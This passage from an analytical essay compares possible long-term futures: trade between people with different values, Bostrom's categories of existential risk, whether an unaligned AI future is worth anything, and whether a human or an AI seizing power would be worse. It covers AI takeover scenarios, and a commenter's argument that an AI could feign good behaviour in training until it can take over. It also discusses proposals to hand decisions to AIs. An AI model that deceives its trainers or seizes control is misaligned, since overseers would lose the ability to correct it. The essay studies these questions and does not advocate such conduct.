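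Carlsmith similarly attributes much of the problem to the idea of a single agent optimising everything. People have always had different values, and they get along partly because nobody has unchecked power over everyone else. One of his readers adds that people often benefit from sharing the world with others whose values differ. Each person has far less relative power among 8 billion people than among 800 million, but probably no one would be better off in the smaller population. Ben's 10% of a small world may be worth less to him than 1% of a large one.

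### Trade between different values

People who disagree can still do well if each can trade away what they care about least. In Forethought's main example, most people want a future that looks good by ordinary standards, with happy, free and varied lives, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if one was much larger than the other.

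Such deals can work whenever people value different places, want things at different times, or can share a project that serves both their purposes. For example, some people might want a future full of bliss and others one full of wisdom, and a society of blissful, wise beings could suit both. Suppose Ada and Ben each put 10 units into a joint project that is 90% as good, for each of them, as using all 20 units their own way. Each gets a value of 18, compared with 10 from separate projects. If the joint project were only 40% as good, each would get 8, and separate projects would be better for both.

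Forethought doubts that many deals of this kind are possible between people whose wishes are all unlimited. If Ada and Ben each have a very specific idea of perfection, hardly any compromise will be half as good to both of them as their own ideal. People with similar values may have less to gain from trade. Two believers in different gods, for example, both want resources for worship and can't worship both gods at once. Either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist.

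Much depends on what share of the people with unlimited wishes have good ones. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with unlimited wishes as in the whole population. If 1 person in 1,000 is altruistic, for example, altruists would make up about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies, and would control about 1% of those galaxies if everyone had equal power and no deals were possible.

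It also matters when people agree on a division. If they agreed now, those with mostly ordinary wishes might gladly give up remote galaxies in return for security and comfort. Once they are rich enough to have both, only their unlimited wishes will remain unmet, and they will want the galaxies for themselves.

Ben can trade only if he owns something. He can bargain with 10 units of his own, but not with a weight of 0.1 in somebody else's sum, because then the system decides everything. Concentrated power also makes trade less useful because fewer outlooks are present. Suppose one person in a million would, after reflection, care about what really matters. Among 8 billion people there would be about 8,000 of them, who could bargain for a share of the future. A random group of 100 rulers would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one. Equal votes don't guarantee trade either, since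 a majority that merely dislikes something might ban it even if a minority values it highly.

Trade also gives people opportunities to make threats, as the trolls did in the bargain over hell. Forethought admits that it hasn't studied threats closely, but thinks they could make a future of compromise worse than extinction. The danger is greater if happiness can't make up for suffering and the value of good things has a ceiling. A rich civilisation would soon reach that ceiling. More good things would then add nothing, but every threat carried out would still make matters worse.

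MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value would be less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, some of these arguments persuaded him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and more detailed analysis then lowered it to between 5% and 10%. These figures compare the expected future with the best achievable one, so they don't measure how much of a fair future's value an unfair one would keep. A fair future might also fall far short of the best.

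Someone who expects only conflict may conclude that they should try to become Ada. In an example from Forethought, nobody's values converge, you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. Increasing your power a hundredfold would raise that to a millionth. In a second case, values converge widely, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would have 10% of its possible value. You would then do as much good by raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000. Forethought thinks a person could do better than that over a career, and so recommends acting mainly as if convergence is possible. This recommendation depends heavily on that judgement about careers, which is hard to check.

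### Bostrom's narrow futures

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) divided existential catastrophes into several types, some of which humanity survives. He called sudden extinction a *bang*. A *shriek* is a future in which humanity's descendants gain far greater abilities but achieve only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". A future devoted to Ada's wishes alone could be a shriek if those wishes were peculiar enough.

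*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced shrieks with a broader class called *flawed realisation*, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed. Bostrom describes such futures as comparable in seriousness to extinction. They are comparable in the amount lost, since a future with 1% of its possible value loses 99%, and extinction loses 100%. But the remaining 1% matters to someone choosing between the two, because even 1% of the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's conservative estimate is 100 trillion lives.

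Bostrom's rule of thumb for reducing these risks, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. The rule has odd implications when people can either accept the uneven future or hold out for the equal one and risk getting nothing. If the uneven future counts as OK, following the rule means accepting it unless the equal one is certain. If it counts as a catastrophe, following the rule means holding out for any chance of the equal future, even one in a billion. Bostrom says the rule isn't an absolute principle, and a case like this needs an estimate of how good the uneven future is.

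### When to hold out for a fair weighting

With the original totals, accepting the uneven future gives 12. Holding out gives 18 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the chance of success is *p*, holding out is better when

18*p* > 12

or when *p* is more than 2/3. An uneven future worth two thirds as much as a fair one is therefore worth refusing only if the chance of getting the fair one, rather than nothing, is better than two in three. (This leaves out any effect that a known policy of refusing might have on what Ada proposes.)

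Sometimes holding out would only delay the uneven future. If the delay loses no value, those cases don't affect the decision, and holding out is better if success is more than twice as likely as ending up with nothing. A risk of something worse makes holding out less attractive. If there is a 10% chance that it leads to the hostile future, with its total of −9, the chance of success has to be above about 72%. The possibility of later reform also favours accepting the uneven future. If that future has a 50% chance of turning into the equal one almost immediately, it is worth 15, and the chance of success has to be above 83%.

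Ben and Cleo have much less to lose than you might think from the total. Each gets 1 by accepting and 6 if holding out succeeds, so they should hold out if the chance of success is above one in six. The next table gives the corresponding figures for the 100 units.

| How utility grows | Hold out for a higher total if the chance is above | Hold out for Ben's sake if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
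| Stops at 10 units | never | never |
| Logarithm | 86% | 66% |
| Square root | 71% | 21% |
| Linear | never | 0% |

If people's wishes are quickly satisfied, Ben and someone who adds up utilities will nearly always give the same advice. The more it takes to satisfy those wishes, the more often the two will disagree. Suppose holding out in the original example has a 40% chance of success. Ben's and Cleo's expected utilities would each rise from 1 to 2.4, and Ada's would fall from 10 to 2.4. Two of the three would vote to take the risk, although it would reduce the expected total from 12 to 7.2.

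## Whether a future without human values is worth nothing

If people hold out for a fair weighting and fail, they get the empty outcome, which has so far counted as zero. It is zero for Ada, Ben and Cleo because their scale is defined to start there. But other minds could exist in that future, and the table leaves them out. Depending on how good or bad their lives were, the empty future could be worth more than the uneven future's 12 or less than the hostile future.

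Adding the column doesn't change the argument about complaints. However happy the newcomers are, Ada, Ben and Cleo would each still be better off in the uneven future, and minds that never exist can't complain. But the column does matter to anyone who counts future lives. Parfit's case against extinction relied on later generations who would otherwise never live, and someone who accepts it needs a reason to count those lives but not those of happy machines.

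### No minds, happy minds and suffering minds

A universe of paperclips with nobody in it seems to be worth nothing. But it may be worse than a human extinction that leaves the galaxies alone, because the machine making the paperclips could take galaxies where aliens would otherwise have lived good lives.

A future under AI control could also contain minds whose lives people would consider worth living, even if those minds want nothing that people want. The AI itself might be conscious and enjoy its work. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* discusses a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that whether an AI's welfare matters is a separate question from whether the world it wants would be good, and that the link between them is complicated. A conscious AI might deserve kindness, as a dog does, without knowing of anything worth doing with a galaxy, while an AI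 with no feelings might fill the galaxy with happy people. The goals of an AI in control would determine what exists everywhere, so they matter far more to the long-run future than its own experiences do.

Christiano also doubts that good lives would come about by accident. If nobody is trying to produce happy minds, a paperclip factory will contain only as many of them as it needs to make paperclips. That would be a small fraction of the number possible, but it could still be many. Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives covers only humans on Earth, and the rest of the universe could support vastly more. Even a millionth of Bostrom's figure would be 10 billion happy workers, more than the number of people alive today.

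The workers might also be miserable. Pain evolved in a wide range of animals, which suggests that it is a simple way to control behaviour, and a superintelligence might build it into the machines that work for it. Humans feel for one another partly because their ancestors depended on one another. A superintelligence with no rivals and no need for allies might never consider whether its workers suffered. But engineers already make robots that avoid damage without, as far as anyone knows, suffering, so a designer may have easier methods than evolution had.

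Suppose there is an 80% chance that the future contains no minds, a 15% chance that it contains happy minds with a total utility of 20, and a 5% chance that it contains miserable minds with a total utility of −60. The expected value is 3 − 3 = 0. If suffering counts double, the expected value is −3. Zero is therefore only an estimate, and someone more hopeful about happy machines, or more worried about suffering, should use a different number.

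### Why most goals might leave nothing of value

Yudkowsky thinks a future has to inherit a great deal from human morals to be worth anything. In his best-known example, a mind has nearly every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition. It works out the best possible experience and replays it everywhere until the end of time. A weaker mind with the same flaw might live a fairly ordinary life, because it couldn't remake much of the world. A superintelligence could remake all of it, and would spend resources on things its goal left out only if doing so helped achieve that goal.

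The argument depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten ingredients, each with a score between 0 and 1. If the future's worth is the average of the scores, a future that lacks one ingredient and is perfect in the others is worth 0.9. If its worth is the product of the scores, it is worth 0. With multiplication, even a score of 0.9 on every ingredient gives only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if the ingredients combine in a way close to multiplication, and people also disagree about whether they do. Someone who thinks only bliss matters has one ingredient on the list and would consider the endless replay an excellent future.

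Whether a future without human values is worth nothing also depends on what AIs would want. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people often dismiss AI futures because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that AIs will have more or less random preferences unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort. The paper is based partly on a Twitter poll, which is evidence about why people hold this view but little evidence about whether it is true. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward behaviour they like, so the resulting goals probably aren't random.

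An AI that cared even very slightly about people might spare them. In a public exchange with Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, Christiano disputed that an AI would care so little about humans that it would just kill them. An AI that controlled billions of galaxies could leave humanity the solar system while giving up almost nothing. Ada, Ben and Cleo might then be well above zero, so the outcome wouldn't be empty. But the AI would have to care about people in the right way. One that valued only the continued existence of the human species might keep people unconscious in containers.

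### Whether machines could be good successors

Many people feel that humanity should be happy for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks comparing AIs to corporations is just as accurate. The descendants might then resemble an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe and maximises something like profit. He also worries that companies will learn to make AIs *look* sympathetic, and that people who ask whether such an AI's goals are any good will seem like monsters.

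He nevertheless thinks that some *unaligned* AIs, meaning AIs that don't aim at what humans want, would be good successors. By this he means that he would rather hand one of them the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

He supports this with a thought experiment. A civilisation that doubts it can build a safe AI instead simulates a planet, waits for intelligent life to evolve there, and hands the real world over to the simulated people. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another, and all of them would avoid the 10% risk. But selfish civilisations would keep their own planet and also accept the gift, so a careful civilisation would first test whether the simulated people would have made the same gift in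 its place. If only one civilisation in ten would, it should expect to run about ten simulations.

Nobody could do this at present, and Christiano doesn't offer it as a practical plan. But it is hard to believe that people who evolved much as humans did would be worthless because their planet was 10% smaller. At least some minds other than ours therefore seem fit to inherit the universe. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that these people would be good successors because their values resembled human ones. We can also infer much less from the thought experiment about an AI that a company has trained to do office work.

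In 2018, Christiano guessed that the flourishing of unaligned AIs might recover about 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building them. He was very unsure, and thought that more reflection could lower the figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. In the three-person example, the equal future is worth 18, so an empty outcome that recovered a quarter of this would be worth 4.5. The uneven future would still be better, at 12. But holding out for a fair weighting would be less of a gamble, because failure would cost less. With a probability *p* of success, it is worthwhile when

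18*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) > 12

or when *p* is above about 56%, instead of 67%. If the recovery were 90%, the empty outcome would be worth 16.2 and would beat the uneven one outright. Ben would still get nothing from it, so someone who judges the future only by what happens to Ada, Ben and Cleo has no reason to change the zero.

Christiano himself would much prefer an AI that does what people want over an unaligned one, even if the unaligned one is probably good. People who keep control can study the question for longer and may decide to hand over the universe later, but they can't take it back once they have handed it over.

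In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom questions whether human values should prevail. He suggests that powerful beings elsewhere in the cosmos may have norms, and that people may have both moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. Insisting on human norms at all costs might be arrogant, like ignoring every social convention in favour of one's own convictions. The paper is a draft, and the beings it describes may not exist. Even if they do, a machine that turned everything into paperclips would be unlikely to respect their norms.

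### Neighbours who like paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two fears that people often treat as one. The first is that AIs will kill everyone and take their property. The second is that AIs will decide what happens to distant galaxies and use them for something worthless. He imagines a liberal society with a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind, honest and law-abiding, but they spend their spare money filling their garages with paperclips. Most people would think this was the sect's own business, like stamp collecting.

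Suppose the sect is unusually clever and hard-working. It grows rich through fair trade that also makes everyone else better off, and its members eventually own most of the resources within reach. Everyone else keeps a secure backyard that is huge by today's standards, and the sect turns nearly all the rest of the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he also thinks it would be very different from murder, and wouldn't justify the violence people may use against someone trying to kill them.

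An AI that behaved like the sect would leave Ben about as well off as a lopsided weighting among humans would. In the example where 1 unit buys a good life, Ben gets that unit and Ada gets 98. If Ada spends most of hers on shrines to herself, Ben may not care whether she or a peaceful paperclipper has them. His future depends on whether whoever has the power respects what is his, so a weighting that gives nearly everything to a non-human can be better for him than one that gives everything to a human who ignores him.

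Carlsmith also asks whether AIs' wishes should go into the aggregation. If AIs whose interests matter morally already live alongside humans when somebody runs CEV, it would be arbitrary to leave them out because they aren't human. If they were left out because their values differ from ours, the same reason would justify leaving out many humans. Arbital's practical reason for excluding other mammals is that they aren't helping with the project and won't get angry. That reason wouldn't apply to AIs that had done much of the work. On this view, a future shaped only by human wishes could weigh wishes unfairly even if every human had the same weight.

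He doesn't extend this tolerance to AIs that want to murder people, or to anyone who wants suffering slaves in their backyard. He also admits that respecting other people's rights isn't enough for a good future. A society could obey all its laws while love, joy and even consciousness gradually disappeared, unless someone who cared about them had the power to preserve them.

### Takeover by a human or by an AI

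Rule by one person is the most uneven weighting possible, since only the ruler's wishes count. Davidson compares it with rule by an AI, starting with the average character of humans and AIs. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from selfishness during their lives. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and can watch them far more closely than any society watches its members. He therefore expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than the average human does.

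But the human or AI that took over would not be an average one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human is equally likely to have any of three characters, which would lead to futures worth 2, 4 or 6. An AI is also equally likely to have any of three characters, but they would lead to futures worth −5, 8 or 12. The AI is better on average, with 5 against 4. If only the worst character of each kind would seize power, however, the future is worth 2 under the human and −5 under the AI. The range of possible outcomes is wider for AI because people know less about what values future systems will have, so learning that an AI has taken over could be much worse news.

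Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the danger. Whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it is *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people control and correct it. Developers might fail to make it corrigible and still succeed in making it kind. In the example, suppose the AI has the worst character in a share *s* of AI takeovers and an average character in the rest. The expected value is then 5 − 10*s*, which is better than the human's 2 if *s* is below 30%.

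He is also more worried about human rulers than the example suggests. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and someone who would seize the whole world is likely to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Such a person might also be cruel for the sake of it, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. He allows that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to mistreat people. He adds that an AI able to take over would probably be very competent, and so less likely to make disastrous mistakes such as mishandling threats. But a human ruler who took an AI's advice could do equally well.

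These arguments are why Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad. He assumes an AI with partly human values, so they don't support a future with none. Even in his more pessimistic version, an AI trained mostly on automated tasks cares somewhat about being helpful and honest. Such training might give it a keen desire to make progress every minute, or a dislike of running out of time, and it might waste much of the future as a result. Davidson still expects it to create a lot of value by human standards.

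### Replies to Davidson

One reader of the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note concluded that a human takeover would probably be better after all. Several others argued that Davidson underestimates how strongly an AI takeover would indicate that the AI has bad values, because it would suggest that AI is hard to align with human values in general. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and an AI takes over in 5% of easy worlds and 45% of hard ones. If an AI does take over, there is a 90% chance that the world is a hard one. If the AI's rule is worth 10 in an easy world and nothing in a hard one, its expected value falls from 5 before the takeover to 1 after it, which is less than the human's 2.

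One commenter argued that an AI's good behaviour during training is weak evidence of its goals, because a clever enough AI would behave well whatever its goals were, to earn rewards until it could take over. Others debated whether Claude, Anthropic's AI system, is kind or only plays a kind character. There may be no difference if it plays the character in every situation, but nobody has seen how an AI behaves once it controls the world.

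Another commenter said that AI systems often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. For example, a system that was supposed to identify tumours in photographs learned to identify rulers instead. Someone replied that this doesn't refute Davidson's claim that AIs will care about things humans can understand, since people understand what rulers are. That is true, but it doesn't help his case much, because a goal that people understand, such as filling the universe with rulers or paperclips, can still be worthless.

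The risk of extinction may be the best reason to prefer a human ruler. Hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, and most of what people want beyond food and comfort involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. A sceptic answered that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, but a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't. Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced them with whatever he preferred, and AI companions might be funnier and more attractive than human ones. This possibility weakens the argument, but a ruler who keeps even a few million people alive leaves people who might one day live under better rules.

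Readers also disagreed about how long a bad human ruler would last. A human ruler could die or have a change of heart, but would probably ask a superintelligence how to become immortal and stay in power, which would remove much of this advantage.

One reader guessed that a dictator would make life bad nearby but wouldn't much care about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. Another replied that a selfish ruler would send out probes to collect every galaxy's energy to live as long as possible, and would have no reason to leave any for other people. Both are plausible, depending on whether limited resources could satisfy the ruler's wishes.

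Davidson's premise that AI systems have good character describes the models of early 2025. The evidence his readers had then came mostly from simple games. In one experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human players. A commenter noted that the model had nothing to lose. In June 2026, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) still maintained that AIs are nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. The same essay concedes that current AIs lack consistent preferences over time, so an AI's kind answer today may be weak evidence of what it would do tomorrow. It supports handing over important decisions only after strong evidence that AIs aren't scheming, including good behaviour in important situations where they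 could have misbehaved. Davidson's argument needs that kind of evidence, about systems that act on their own, more than further evidence that AIs are polite in conversation.

Bentham's Bulldog goes further than Davidson and argues that the best future is one in which AIs make most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future optimised for a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one optimised for the correct view, and that a future nobody deliberately optimises would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Ordinary human control might therefore achieve less than 1% of the possible value. The proposal is to hand these decisions to AIs that care about morality and listen to arguments, and humans could keep the resources near Earth. The argument is for better judges of what is valuable, so it does not support a future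 devoted to making paperclips.

### When one ruler is worse than nobody

People who rank human takeover far above AI takeover may have to accept the awkward conclusion that a human takeover is desirable if it prevents an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would lose 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover would lose all of it, and a human who seized power would prevent any AI from doing so. A human takeover would then look desirable to anyone who thought the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. If the human takeover instead led to the uneven future, which loses a third of the equal future's value, the chance would have to be above a third. This assumes that the attempt succeeds and doesn't itself make an AI takeover more likely, for example by speeding up a race. It also ignores any objection to seizing power other than the lost value.

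It matters even more what kind of person the ruler is. Suppose Ada takes over, and there is a chance *h* that she brings about the hostile future, (10, 1, −20), and otherwise the uneven one, (10, 1, 1). Measured against a truly empty outcome, the expected total is

12(1 − *h*) − 9*h* = 12 − 21*h*

which is above zero if *h* is less than about 57%. Cleo's expected utility is 1 − 21*h*. She would be better off with nobody in charge, and nobody left, if the chance that Ada is cruel to her is more than about 5%.
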